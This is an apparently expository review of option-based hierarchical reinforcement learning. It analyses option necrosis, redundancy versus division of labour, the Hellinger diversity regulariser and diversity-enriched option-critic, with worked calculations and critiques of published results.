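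The table gives the average number of steps to the goal at the end of training. With the step cost, the agents in the last column took random actions throughout training, and every option stopped after one step.

| Options | Goal reward, no random actions | Goal reward, repaired after episode 500 | Step cost, no random actions | Step cost, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
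| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

With the step cost, a single-option agent reached the goal in 99.9 per cent of attempts, up from 3.7 per cent. One option was therefore enough to reach the goal reliably, though not always by the best path. In the one run that Liu and Jing mapped, the exploring agent's single option still preferred a wrong action in 37 cells. Adding options to agents that explored this way made them slower.

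### Eight options that fail in different cells

Adding options did not improve the individual options, but it made it less common for all of them to be necrotic in the same cell. In the setting Liu and Jing studied in most detail, with the step cost and frequent random jumps, the average option was necrotic in 59.0 per cent of cells with one option and 59.4 per cent with eight. The share of cells in which every option was necrotic fell from 59.0 to 36.5, 15.5 and 3.9 per cent as the number of options rose. With the goal reward, that share fell from 47.5 to 3.3 per cent.

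If each option fails in a share p of cells and the failures are independent, all k options fail in the same cell in a share pᵏ of cells. With p = 0.59 and eight options, this share is 1.5 per cent, less than half the measured rate. Liu and Jing attribute the difference to the options training together and sharing experience and value estimates.

A simpler explanation comes from the grid itself. Suppose each option had one fixed action in each cell, chosen at random from the four. It would be wrong with probability 3/4 in the 38 cells with one correct action, and with probability 1/2 in the 65 cells with two. The expected share of cells in which k such options are all wrong would be (38 × 0.75ᵏ + 65 × 0.5ᵏ)/103.

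| Options | pᵏ with p = 0.59 | Random action in each cell | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 59.0% |
| 2 | 34.8% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 12.1% | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| 8 | 1.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Random choices match the measured rates almost exactly. The joint rate exceeds pᵏ because cells with only one correct action are harder for every option, so training the options together need not be the cause. Matching four averages doesn't prove that the options' choices were random, but it leaves little evidence that training had improved them in this version of the task.

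Liu and Jing also offer a rule of thumb that k options are worth about k/2 independent attempts. But they calculated that eight options were worth 6.2 attempts here and 4.1 with the goal reward, so the rule only fits the goal reward.

The agent can still improve because the policy over options learns which option happens to go the right way in each cell. Similarly, the coin-toss options described earlier had no roles of their own but still let the agent walk left. Liu and Jing prove that a hierarchical agent whose options always stop after one step is equivalent to a non-hierarchical agent that chooses among option-action pairs.

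The policy over options made these choices only moderately well. With eight options, its preferred option was right in about 53 per cent of cells, compared with 41 per cent for the agent with one option. In 42.7 per cent of cells, it preferred a wrong option even though a correct one was available. Some of the improvement may come from random choices between options, which were still enabled during evaluation. If an agent's only option keeps moving it into a wall, it has no other option to choose, but an agent with eight options can escape by choosing a different one at random.

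The step counts for this version are hard to reconcile with the description of its random jumps. If half of all moves end in a random free cell, these jumps alone should bring any agent to the goal within about 208 steps on average, but single-option agents averaged 959.5. The jumps may have been rarer than the description suggests. The discrepancy does not change how the necrosis test works, because the test depends only on the grid's layout and each option's preferred actions.

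### Redundancy or division of labour

Adding options can raise the score through redundancy, where several options attempt the same job and one can succeed if another fails, or through a division of labour, where each option does its own part of the task. A person can name a distinct role for each option only when there is a division of labour.

The fall in joint failures does not by itself favour redundancy over a division of labour. Suppose four options each handle one of four equally large rooms perfectly and fail everywhere else. Each option fails in 75 per cent of cells, but they never all fail in the same cell. Independent options with the same failure rate would all fail in 0.75⁴, or about 32 per cent, of cells. Specialists should fail together much less often than independent options. Liu and Jing's options failed together more often than pᵏ predicts and about as often as random ones,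 which is strong evidence against a division of labour in this setting.

The repair experiment also suggests that the task did not need several roles, because fixing the policy of one option was enough. When agents explored throughout training, going from one option to eight raised the average option's failure rate by 21 percentage points. Specialisation could explain this, but the agents with eight options also needed 135 more steps to reach the goal. Liu and Jing's explanation, that eight options share the same amount of training and are harder to choose between, seems more likely.

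Redundant options can also look distinct. Two options that each assign a random fixed action to every cell would disagree in three quarters of the cells on average, for a total variation distance of 0.75. Colouring the grid by the option in use could reveal patches that look like roles, but they would only show where each option happened to be right. Liu and Jing suggest that methods for making options more diverse be judged by how much they reduce shared failures at a fixed number of options. That would measure useful redundancy, but a person might still be unable to say what any option does.

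### How far the result carries

Liu and Jing repeated part of the experiment with neural networks in two continuous versions of the four rooms, one where actions moved the agent directly and one where they changed its velocity. Single-option agents without extra exploration took 977 and 970 steps. Random actions reduced these to 299 and 250, and a bonus for high policy entropy reduced them to 207 and 156. With the entropy bonus, adding options made the agents slower in both environments. The velocity version used a temperature of 0.5, so the failure does not depend on a temperature as low as 0.001.

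However, the necrosis test requires knowing the best actions, so it could not measure how often the neural options failed together, and the evidence for redundancy among them comes from performance alone. The 2016 Atari agents already had a penalty against policies becoming too deterministic, which may have prevented much of the necrosis seen in the grid. The grid is also small enough for one option to store the best action for every cell. Dividing the work among options might matter more in a task too complex for a single policy.

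The conclusion about termination covers only rules that maximise the task reward. Liu and Jing leave open whether a rule with a different objective, such as one with a deliberation cost, could help. Ammoura and colleagues, who propose a value-gap cost, offer some evidence that it could. They trained agents in Pinball and moved the target after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the value-gap cost reached the target 52 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a fixed cost and 15 per cent for a falling cost. But results varied widely across the ten runs, and the experiment included no agent that always stopped its option, so it does not show that lasting options caused the faster recovery.

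### Earlier evidence for exploration

Other researchers had found before Liu and Jing that the benefit of a hierarchy came from something other than its apparent structure. *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) investigated the link between options and exploration. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) returned to the question with four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents made good progress on these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost none.

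Nachum and colleagues tested four possible explanations, two about training and two about exploration. In training, decisions that last longer might carry rewards back to earlier decisions faster, and meaningful high-level actions, such as "move to this position", might be easier to learn about than joint forces. In exploration, longer or more meaningful actions might lead the robot to more useful experience.

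Most of the experiments used HIRO, a method in which a high-level policy sets a target position every ten steps and a single low-level policy tries to reach it. Nachum and colleagues first varied how long each high-level decision lasted, separately for training and for collecting experience. Training with decisions longer than one step helped, especially in two tasks, but lengthening them further brought no consistent gain. Longer decisions while collecting experience had a somewhat stronger effect, though neither change explained the whole advantage over ordinary agents.

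They then trained an ordinary agent alongside the hierarchical one, using 70 per cent its own experience and 30 per cent the hierarchical agent's. With rewards added up over three steps during training, the ordinary agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one in every task except the maze without blocks, where it was slightly worse. It could therefore learn the tasks without using high-level actions once it had good experience.

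Finally, Nachum and colleagues tried to produce that experience without a hierarchy. One method switched at random between an agent trained on the task and another trained to reach random positions. The other, called Switching Ensemble, trained five agents on the same task reward and switched among them at random. Each method matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration.

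Switching Ensemble resembles Liu and Jing's redundant options, since none of its five policies had an assigned role. But it usually worked better when each policy stayed in control for several steps, whereas forcing options to stop made little difference in the grid. This is probably because a robot needs sustained movement to travel any distance, while an agent in the grid changes position with a single step.

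Nachum and colleagues also report that modularity helped, but they compared only separate networks for each policy with one shared network that had separate outputs. The separate networks performed better, but this does not show that those networks had separate functions.

Later work supports part of their conclusion. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) analysed tasks with no randomness and a reward only at the goal. Its theory suggests that skills help exploration more than they help learning from existing experience, and that fixed sequences of actions can make learning harder.

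But exploration cannot explain every benefit. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, point out that hierarchical agents also do better when they learn from a fixed dataset and cannot explore. In one maze task, a hierarchical method succeeded 90 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for a method without a hierarchy. They attribute part of the gap to nearby subgoals, for which a dataset is more likely to contain good actions. They then trained a single policy using subgoals from the data, which matched or beat the hierarchical methods across their tests. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested robot tasks with datasets of up to a billion steps. They found that methods made better use of the extra data when they reduced the number of steps over which an agent had to learn values or choose actions. Both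 studies concern agents that pursue subgoals, so their results may not apply to latent options.

Klissarov and colleagues list transfer as one of the three main benefits of hierarchy, along with exploration and working out which decisions led to a reward. Nachum and colleagues did not test transfer, and the goal never moves in Liu and Jing's experiments. Redundant options might still help after the goal changes, because the policy over options could learn to pick different ones without retraining the options themselves. Redundancy could therefore also explain the faster recovery that Bacon and colleagues found.

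## A regulariser that pushes option policies apart

In *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer*, Hyun, Choi and Kwak (2019) tried to make option-critic's options more distinct. They kept the deliberation cost and added a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective, to push the options' policies apart. They assumed that options would have mutually exclusive roles if their policies assigned different probabilities to the actions in the same state.

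They call this disentangling the options, but the regulariser only pushes the option policies apart. They examined in one task whether each option also controls its own aspect of the behaviour.

### Two measures of distance

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two sets of action probabilities, P and Q, is

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

The logarithm compares an action's probability under P with its probability under Q, and the divergence is the average of this logarithm over actions drawn from P. The divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If an agent is following P, the divergence is the average evidence each action gives an observer for P over Q.

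The divergence is 0 for identical policies and has no upper limit. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) treats it as infinite, by convention, if P sometimes takes an action that Q never takes. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. If P chooses evenly between two actions and Q takes the first one 99 per cent of the time, D(P‖Q) is about 1.61 nats and D(Q‖P) is about 0.64 nats.

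The Hellinger distance is

H(P, Q) = √[½ Σₐ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²] = √[1 − Σₐ √(P(a) · Q(a))]

The sum in the last expression measures how much the policies overlap. It is 1 for identical policies and 0 for policies with no action in common, so the distance runs from 0 to 1. The distance is the same in both directions. Gibbs and Su leave out the factor of ½, which gives a maximum of √2, so distances from different papers are not always comparable.

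Suppose an agent has four actions, and option A takes them with probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) while option B has (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). The last two actions add nothing to the Hellinger distance because both options give them the same probability. For each of the first two, the square roots of the probabilities differ by 0.837 − 0.316, or about 0.52, which is 0.27 when squared. Half the sum of the two squares is also 0.27, and the Hellinger distance is the square root of that, about 0.52. The KL divergence is 0.7 ln 7 − 0.1 ln 7, or about 1.17 nats.

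| Option A | Option B | Hellinger distance | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.52 | 1.17 |
| (0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) | (0.0001, 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 0.99 | 9.2 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | infinite |

Hyun and colleagues chose the Hellinger distance for the regulariser because it is bounded. Researchers often use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to pull two distributions together, which works because it cannot fall below 0. But a program that pushes policies apart could increase this divergence without limit, and the regulariser would eventually outweigh the task reward. They also considered the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and bounded, but unlike the Hellinger distance, it has no exact formula for the continuous policies they wanted to train.

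### The term in the loss

The regulariser is the mean Hellinger distance over all pairs of options. With m options, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs:

R = [2 / (m(m − 1))] · Σ_{i<j} H(π_i, π_j)

Four options form six pairs. If two were identical and all other pairs were completely distinct, R would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

Training minimises a loss, so a term that should grow has to enter it with a negative sign:

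L = L_option-critic − 0.007 · R

Hyun and colleagues write only that they add the distance to the loss, which would pull the options together. But the distances grew in their experiments, so their program must have subtracted the distance instead. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Diversity-Enriched Regularizer for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use a different distance and write the minus sign explicitly.

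Hyun and colleagues used the weight of 0.007 in every task, so the regulariser could never change the loss by more than 0.007. Because the regulariser favours policies that rule out one another's actions, it could make them deterministic. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, the team therefore kept every action's probability at 0.0001 or above, which gives the values in the third row of the table. They also kept the usual bonus for random policies. In a game with 18 actions, policies can be random and still almost completely distinct, because four options could each choose evenly among four or five actions of their own.

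R does not depend on where an action leads or what it achieves, so options can score highly without having roles that a person could name. The two options on the chessboard that disagree in every cell would get the highest possible score. A high score can still be useful, because in a grid with four moves, four completely distinct options must between them choose all four moves in every cell, and at least one always goes the right way. The options could then never all fail in the same cell, which is the kind of failure that Liu and Jing found to explain performance.

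### Ten tasks with four options

Hyun and colleagues trained agents with four options on six Atari games for 10 million steps each, and on four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator for 2 million steps each. In the MuJoCo tasks, the agent moves a simulated robot by applying forces at its joints. They compared option-critic, with and without the regulariser, to A2C, the standard method without options that both versions build on. They trained each agent five times. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation.

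| Task | No options (A2C) | Option-critic | Option-critic with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 347 ± 92 | 319 ± 52 | 306 ± 33 |
| Asterix | 4,413 ± 1,318 | 4,322 ± 1,503 | 3,986 ± 584 |
| Breakout | 355 ± 38 | 350 ± 59 | 355 ± 25 |
| Hero | 15,834 ± 3,460 | 14,714 ± 2,264 | 15,230 ± 2,640 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,361 ± 384 | 1,935 ± 170 | 1,911 ± 344 |
| Seaquest | 1,702 ± 51 | 1,688 ± 50 | 1,724 ± 25 |
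| Hopper | 1,299 ± 685 | 1,393 ± 192 | 1,378 ± 256 |
| Walker2d | 1,227 ± 806 | 1,805 ± 785 | 1,664 ± 374 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,422 ± 134 | 1,404 ± 54 | 1,773 ± 551 |
| Swimmer | 34.7 ± 2.0 | 35.0 ± 1.6 | 36.1 ± 1.6 |

The regulariser raised option-critic's average return in five tasks and lowered it in the other five. Every change was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. With only five runs, a modest gain or loss could go unnoticed, but there is no sign that pushing the options apart did serious harm.

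There is also little sign that the regulariser helped. Options had their clearest benefit in Ms. Pac-Man, but both option-critic agents beat A2C by a similar margin there, so the regulariser does not explain the benefit. For the MuJoCo tasks, Hyun and colleagues point out that agents with options have more capacity because they have additional policy networks. This extra capacity can give them an advantage over A2C even if the options have no separate roles.

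### The distances grew in every task

The next table shows how far apart the options were and how much the agent relied on its most-used option.

| Task | Distance, option-critic | Distance, with regulariser | Largest usage share, option-critic | Largest usage share, with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 0.43 | 0.90 | 73.6% | 53.3% |
| Asterix | 0.50 | 0.92 | 99.5% | 56.3% |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.85 | 99.3% | 100% |
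| Hero | 0.52 | 0.93 | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.78 | 0.91 | 41.6% | 60.8% |
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.93 | 100% | 100% |
| Hopper | 0.79 | 0.99 | 100% | 50.8% |
| Walker2d | 0.92 | 1.00 | 79.4% | 75.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.84 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Swimmer | 0.59 | 0.99 | 88.4% | 85.3% |

The regulariser clearly pushed the option policies apart. In Seaquest, the average distance between them rose from 0.29 to 0.93. In the four-action example, a distance of 0.29 corresponds to two options with different most frequent actions, each taken about 49 per cent of the time, with the rest split evenly among the other three. At 0.93, each option would take its most frequent action about 99 per cent of the time.

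Hyun and colleagues also looked at individual policies in Hero, where both agents relied mainly on two options. They compared the options' action probabilities at a few similar moments in the game. Without the regulariser, the two main options had similar probabilities, but with it the options mostly differed. This is better evidence than the average distance because it includes a comparison between options that the agent used.

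The divergence followed nearly the same pattern in Atari, rising in five games (for example, from 0.50 to 7.09 nats in Seaquest) but falling from 10.64 to 7.37 in Ms. Pac-Man. The paper's text names Hero as the exception, but its table shows the divergence for Hero rising from 2.97 to 7.21.

The probability floor probably explains why the divergence fell in Ms. Pac-Man. When every action has a probability of at least 0.0001, the divergence can't exceed about 9.2 nats. The unregularised agent averaged 10.64, so if the paper's figures are in nats, the floor did not apply to it. Some of its options must have given certain actions much smaller probabilities, and a few extreme values can dominate an unbounded average. The Hellinger distance, which such values can't distort in this way, rose from 0.78 to 0.91 in the same game.

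The paper gives the average distance in Breakout as 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The standard deviation must be a mistake, because values between 0 and 1 with that average cannot vary so much.

### Distance between continuous policies

The distances in the MuJoCo tasks are harder to interpret. There, an option chooses the force at each joint from a bell curve with a mean and a spread, σ. For two curves with the same spread and means d apart, the distance is

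H = √[1 − exp(−d²/(8σ²))]

The distance depends only on the ratio of d to σ. It is about 0.63 when the means are two spreads apart, 0.93 at four and 0.99 at six. Suppose one option pushes a joint with an average force of 0.50 and another with 0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1. If both have a spread of 0.01, their distance is 0.99, even though the robot might move almost identically under either. An agent can therefore satisfy the regulariser by making its options more precise, without making them behave differently. The bonus for random policies would normally discourage this, but its weight in MuJoCo was 0.0001, a hundredth of its weight in Atari.

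The distance also grows with the number of joints. If each option chooses the force at each joint independently, the overlap between two options is the product of their overlaps at each joint. Gibbs and Su state this as a general property of the Hellinger distance. Two options with a distance of 0.63 at every joint have a total distance of 0.80 with two joints and 0.97 with six.

The results without the regulariser fit this pattern. The distance is 0.59 for Swimmer, which has two joints, 0.79 for Hopper, which has three, and 0.84 and 0.92 for the two robots with six. Converted to a single joint, all four distances lie between about 0.43 and 0.53. The conversion is rough because the published figures are averages, but it suggests that the options in Walker2d were hardly more distinct per joint than those in Hopper.

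Li and colleagues object to bounded measures in general. They point out that the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum once two distributions no longer overlap, so maximising it does not push them further apart. They make this objection to the Jensen-Shannon divergence and mutual information, but it applies equally to the Hellinger distance.

They propose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the probability in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. For the forces of 0.50 and 0.56, the distance is 0.06 however narrow the curves are. It therefore measures how much the actions differ, though it still doesn't show what those actions achieve.

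Their regulariser also compares each option only with its nearest neighbour instead of averaging over all pairs. If four options consisted of two pairs of duplicates, the mean Hellinger distance could be as high as 0.67, while the distance from each option to its nearest neighbour would be 0. But Li and colleagues used only two options in their experiments, which form a single pair, so they did not test this advantage.

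In MuJoCo's HalfCheetah task, the highest average return over 4 million steps rose from 1,682 with option-critic to 4,323 with the Wasserstein regulariser. The gains were smaller in three other tasks. In Hopper, for example, the return rose from 2,499 to 2,824. Li and colleagues don't report how far apart the options ended up or how often the agent used each one, so the higher returns do not show that the agent used two distinct options.

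They also tested reuse with another hierarchical method, in a task where the agent moves to one of several possible targets. After training, they froze the options and retrained only the high-level policy on a new version of the task. Over six runs, agents with the regulariser adapted faster and reached higher returns. This is direct evidence that the pair of options was reusable, but it does not show what each option contributed.

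### Far apart but unused

In Seaquest, the regularised agent used one of its four options 100 per cent of the time, although the average distance between the options was 0.93. The same happened in HalfCheetah, with a distance of 1.00, and in Breakout, with 0.85. The options were very different by the measure that the regulariser optimises, but in practice each agent followed a single policy.

The Hellinger regulariser addresses only one form of option collapse, in which options become near copies of each other. Its formula contains the policies inside the options but not the policy over options, so it doesn't favour using more options.

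Idle options can even make a high regulariser score easier to reach. The task reward trains an option through the actions it takes while running, but the regulariser compares all four policies whether or not they are running. An idle option can therefore move away from the others without reducing the agent's reward. In Seaquest, three of the six pairs consisted of the active option and an idle one, and the other three of two idle options, so none of the six distances measured a difference between two behaviours that an observer would see. If each pair's distance were weighted by how often the agent used both options, Seaquest's score would be 0.

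Pushing options apart might also make the agent collapse onto a single option sooner. In HalfCheetah, the regularised agent settled on one option after about 200,000 steps, while ordinary option-critic took about 800,000. Hyun and colleagues suggest that this faster convergence caused the higher return. The agent may converge faster because an option forced away from a good policy is likely to become a worse choice, so the policy over options drops it sooner. If so, the largest gain in their MuJoCo results came from abandoning three options quickly.

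In Asterix and Hopper, though, the regulariser spread the agent's time across more options. Ordinary option-critic used one option almost all the time in both tasks. With the regulariser, the agent divided Asterix between two options (56 and 44 per cent) and Hopper mainly among three (51, 32 and 17 per cent). Hyun and colleagues take the Hopper result as a sign that the method encourages the agent to use more options. They do not draw the same contrast for Asterix, because they group it with the games in which both methods used several options, even though ordinary option-critic used a single option there 99.5 per cent of the time.

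The usage shares come from only one run per task, so these changes could be due to chance rather than the regulariser. The paper reports Swimmer twice, and the shares for the same method differ widely between the two runs. The most-used option of ordinary option-critic had a share of 56 per cent in one table and 88 per cent in the other, and the regularised agent's had 60 and 85 per cent.

The mismatch between distance and usage is better supported. The distances and usage shares may come from different runs, but the standard deviation of the distances in HalfCheetah was only 0.002, so the options in the run that produced the usage shares were almost certainly far apart.

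### Maps of where the agent uses each option

Hyun and colleagues looked for distinct roles among the options by plotting the states the agent visited and colouring each one by the option in use. A neural network represents a state as many numbers, so they used t-SNE, which plots the states in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. If an option has its own role, its colour should fill its own region.

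In Hero, the colours formed separate regions for both agents. But the unregularised agent's two main options had similar action probabilities, so separate regions do not show that the options behave differently. Hyun and colleagues make this point, noting that both agents would seem to use their options well if judged by the plot alone.

Walker2d has the opposite mismatch. The colours were thoroughly mixed for ordinary option-critic and clearly separated with the regulariser. Hyun and colleagues interpret this separation as a sign that the options have different functions, yet the options already had an average distance of 0.92 without the regulariser. The plots and the distance can change independently because the plots depend on when the policy over options selects each option, while the distance depends on what an option would do if selected.

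The colours in the Atari plots might also separate because the network calculates each option's value from the same description of the state that the plot displays. States in which the same option has the highest value should therefore lie near one another in that description, even if the options are copies with slightly different value estimates.

The gaps between regions in a t-SNE plot are an especially poor guide to how separate the groups in the data are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any dataset with clusters, there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters that gives exactly the same t-SNE plots. This is because adding a constant to every squared distance between points does not change the plot, but can make all the points nearly equally far apart. When they tested this on measurements of 2,638 cells, a dataset with much weaker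 clusters produced a plot almost indistinguishable from the original.

The altered dataset kept the order of each point's neighbours, so the Walker2d plots are still somewhat informative. Neighbouring states probably used the same option more often with the regulariser. But the plots can't show how sharply the options divided the states, and a person would still need to look at the states in each region to see what they have in common.

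### Swimmer and control by choosing options

The evidence that comes closest to showing that an option has a nameable role is from the Swimmer task. Its reward consists of a forward reward, which is proportional to how far the robot moves, and a control reward, which is higher when the robot uses less force. Hyun and colleagues recorded both rewards while each option was running and compared their distributions.

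With ordinary option-critic, all options had similar control rewards, and the forward rewards of the two main options both centred on 0, though one varied more. With the regulariser, the two main options still had similar control rewards, but their forward rewards differed. Hyun and colleagues conclude that one of these options was optimised for moving forward. Its label in their text does not match the usage table, but the labels would match for both agents if the text started numbering the options one lower than the table. In that case, the forward option was active about 25 per cent of the time and the other main option about 60 per cent.

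This goes beyond action probabilities, because people can understand forward movement and might want to control it. But the histograms do not isolate the effect of each option's own policy. A swimming robot repeats a stroke, and some parts of the stroke move it further than others. If the policy over options always selects one option during the most productive part, that option will have high forward rewards even if its own policy isn't aimed at speed. To separate these explanations, one could run each option alone from the same starting positions and measure how far the robot travels.

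The same experiment would test the use Hyun and colleagues propose for distinct options. They argue that the reward in a complex environment often combines several smaller rewards. If each option focused on a different one, a person could steer the agent by choosing among options, much as a football coach switches between attacking and defensive tactics. The person would need to understand only what selecting an option changes, not every action it takes. In Swimmer, however, both main options had similar control rewards, so the histograms suggest that switching between them would change how much the agent moves forward but not how much effort it uses.

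Hyun and colleagues regard the Swimmer result as a sign that this control is feasible, but do not claim to have achieved it. They conclude that they separated the options but did not succeed in interpreting them. In their account, control also depends on interpretation, because a person has to know what an option does before choosing it for a purpose. The regulariser does not help with this, because it would give an option for swimming forwards the same score as any other policy equally far from the rest.

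## Rewarding diverse options and ending them where they differ

The Hellinger regulariser pushes the options' policies apart, but it does not encourage the agent to use more than one option. Kamat and Precup tried to do both. Their method, Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic (DEOC), adds a bonus to the reward in states where the options' policies differ. A second version, Termination-DEOC, also trains the options to stop in those states, so that the policy over options has to choose again there. They claim that the resulting options, unlike those of option-critic, are "robust, reusable, reliable and interpretable".

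### A bonus for disagreement

With two options, the bonus in a state is the cross entropy between their action probabilities:

B(s) = −Σₐ π₁(a|s) · ln π₂(a|s)

The bonus is the cross entropy between the two options' policies, which is high when the first option often takes actions that the second rarely takes. Cross entropy is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies plus the entropy of the first. For options with action probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the divergence is 1.17 nats and the entropy is 0.94, so the bonus is 2.11.

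Because the bonus includes the entropy, it can be high in a state either because the options disagree there or because both act at random. Two identical options that each go left or right with equal probability get a bonus of 0.69. If the first instead goes left 90 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, the bonus falls to 0.55, even though the options now differ.

The agent learns from a mixture of the task reward R and the bonus:

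R′ = (1 − τ) · R + τ · B(s)

Kamat and Precup set the weight τ to 0.7 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and to 0.2 for the other standard MuJoCo tasks. At a weight of 0.2, a state with a bonus of 1.9 and no task reward gives the agent a reward of 0.38. In tasks that used neural networks, they divided the bonus by five so that it wouldn't outweigh the task reward. They set the bonus to zero in tasks that gave a reward only at a goal, including the four-rooms grid and all their mazes.

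In the published algorithm, the agent receives the same bonus in a state whichever action it takes, so the bonus favours only actions that lead to states where it is already high. The Hellinger regulariser changes the action probabilities directly, whereas this bonus mostly steers the agent towards states where the options already disagree. Kamat and Precup do not report how far apart the policies ended up, so it is unclear whether the bonus made the options more distinct.

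The bonus is even harder to interpret in MuJoCo, where an option outputs joint forces instead of choosing from a list of actions. Kamat and Precup applied a softmax to the action distribution, which turns numbers into positive values that add up to 1, and then computed the cross entropy. This keeps the bonus positive, but it is not obvious what difference in movement it measures.

### One termination update on three states

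Option-critic's termination gradient makes an option more likely to stop when another option has a higher value. Termination-DEOC ignores values and maximises the average of

β_o(s) · D(s), where D(s) = [B(s) − mean of B] / (standard deviation of B)

The mean and standard deviation come from the states in the agent's latest batch of experience, called the buffer. D is positive where the bonus B is above the buffer's average and negative where it is below. The update raises the stopping probability where D is positive and lowers it where D is negative. Without standardization, the update would raise the stopping probability everywhere, because B is always positive, and the options would shrink to single actions.

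Suppose the buffer contains three states with bonuses of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.9, which have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.65. For each state, the network computes a real number and applies a sigmoid to get the stopping probability β. An update with a step size of 1 changes that real number by β(1 − β)D, which is a quarter of D if every stopping probability starts at 0.5.

| State | Bonus | D | Stopping probability after one update |
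|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a room | 0.4 | −0.93 | 0.44 |
| Middle of a room | 0.7 | −0.46 | 0.47 |
| Hallway | 1.9 | +1.39 | 0.59 |

Dividing all three bonuses by 100 would leave D unchanged, so nearly identical options would still learn to stop where their tiny differences are largest. In the four-rooms grid, Kamat and Precup subtracted a running mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the bonus mattered there.

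D also has the same value whichever option is running, so all the options learn to stop in the same kinds of states. A person therefore can't tell them apart by where they stop, which was possible with the hand-designed hallway options.

### Higher returns and more even use

Kamat and Precup repeated the original option-critic four-rooms experiment, in which the goal moves, using four options. Over 300 runs, option-critic and Termination-DEOC learned the first task about equally fast. After the goal moved, Termination-DEOC recovered faster, with a gap of almost 70 steps. This presumably means its episodes were shorter by that amount, since the plot measures steps to the goal. Because the reward bonus was off, the gain must come from the termination objective or from its learning rate, which Kamat and Precup tuned separately for each method.

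The other experiments used two options and 20 runs per method. With the reward bonus alone, Kamat and Precup's agents earned a return almost 2,000 higher than option-critic's in HalfCheetah. Option-critic's agents flipped over and slid along on their backs, while the DEOC agents almost always ran upright. With the termination objective added, the return exceeded option-critic's by as much as 2,000 in HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant over 4 million steps. In Humanoid, a harder task in which a two-legged robot has to run without falling, the difference was almost 2,500 over 10 million steps. The agent also beat PPO, a widely used method without options, by about 800 in Humanoid.

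Some of this improvement may come from the learning rate. In the standard MuJoCo tasks, Termination-DEOC's learning rate was a third of that used for option-critic and DEOC. Kamat and Precup say that the lower rate gave it time to find the states where options should stop. But a lower rate can also prevent the late stagnation and drops in return that they attribute to option-critic's terminations, and they did not train option-critic at the lower rate.

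They also measured how many steps each option was active. Before averaging over the 20 runs, they labelled the more active option in each run as the first option, so that runs favouring different options would not cancel out. Termination-DEOC kept using both options in the MuJoCo tasks, where option-critic had mostly collapsed to one. In Miniworld, a set of simple 3D environments that the agent sees through a camera, Kamat and Precup found that option-critic also kept using both options, and the difference in return between the two methods was smaller.

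Using the options more evenly is better than relying on a single dominant one, but it doesn't show that the options have different roles. Stopping more often gives the policy over options more chances to pick the second option, even if that option is nearly a copy of the first. In Humanoid, option-critic's second option was also fairly active. Kamat and Precup attributed this to noisy terminations, because the agent's return was low. This is reasonable, but they judged the value of switching by the return, and higher returns can have other causes. Nachum and colleagues, for example, obtained much of the benefit of a hierarchy by switching at random among five policies. Kamat and Precup did not test an agent that switched at random.

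DEOC tests the reward bonus on its own, because it keeps option-critic's termination rule. It did better than option-critic in several tasks, but Kamat and Precup report that it still degenerated. In Walker2d its return fell late in training. They attribute this to one option dominating, so that the agent performed badly whenever noise led it to pick the neglected one. But they plotted option activity only for option-critic and Termination-DEOC, so the return is the only evidence that one option dominated in DEOC.

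In the goal-only tasks, Termination-DEOC used the new termination rule without the reward bonus, so these tasks test the rule separately from the bonus. Termination-DEOC beat option-critic in the Miniworld tasks and also beat PPO in Sidewalk, where the agent must follow a path without stepping onto the road.

Because Termination-DEOC keeps every option in use, it learned more slowly than option-critic at first and needed more experience as the number of options grew. It still outperformed option-critic with three and four options. Kamat and Precup consider this need for experience the method's biggest shortcoming.

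### Changing the task

Kamat and Precup tested reuse by training agents on a task and then altering it. In one test, the HalfCheetah robot had to jump a hurdle, which they raised from 1.2 to 2.0 metres after about 2 million steps. Termination-DEOC was ahead before the change. It then adapted faster and kept improving, while option-critic improved little.

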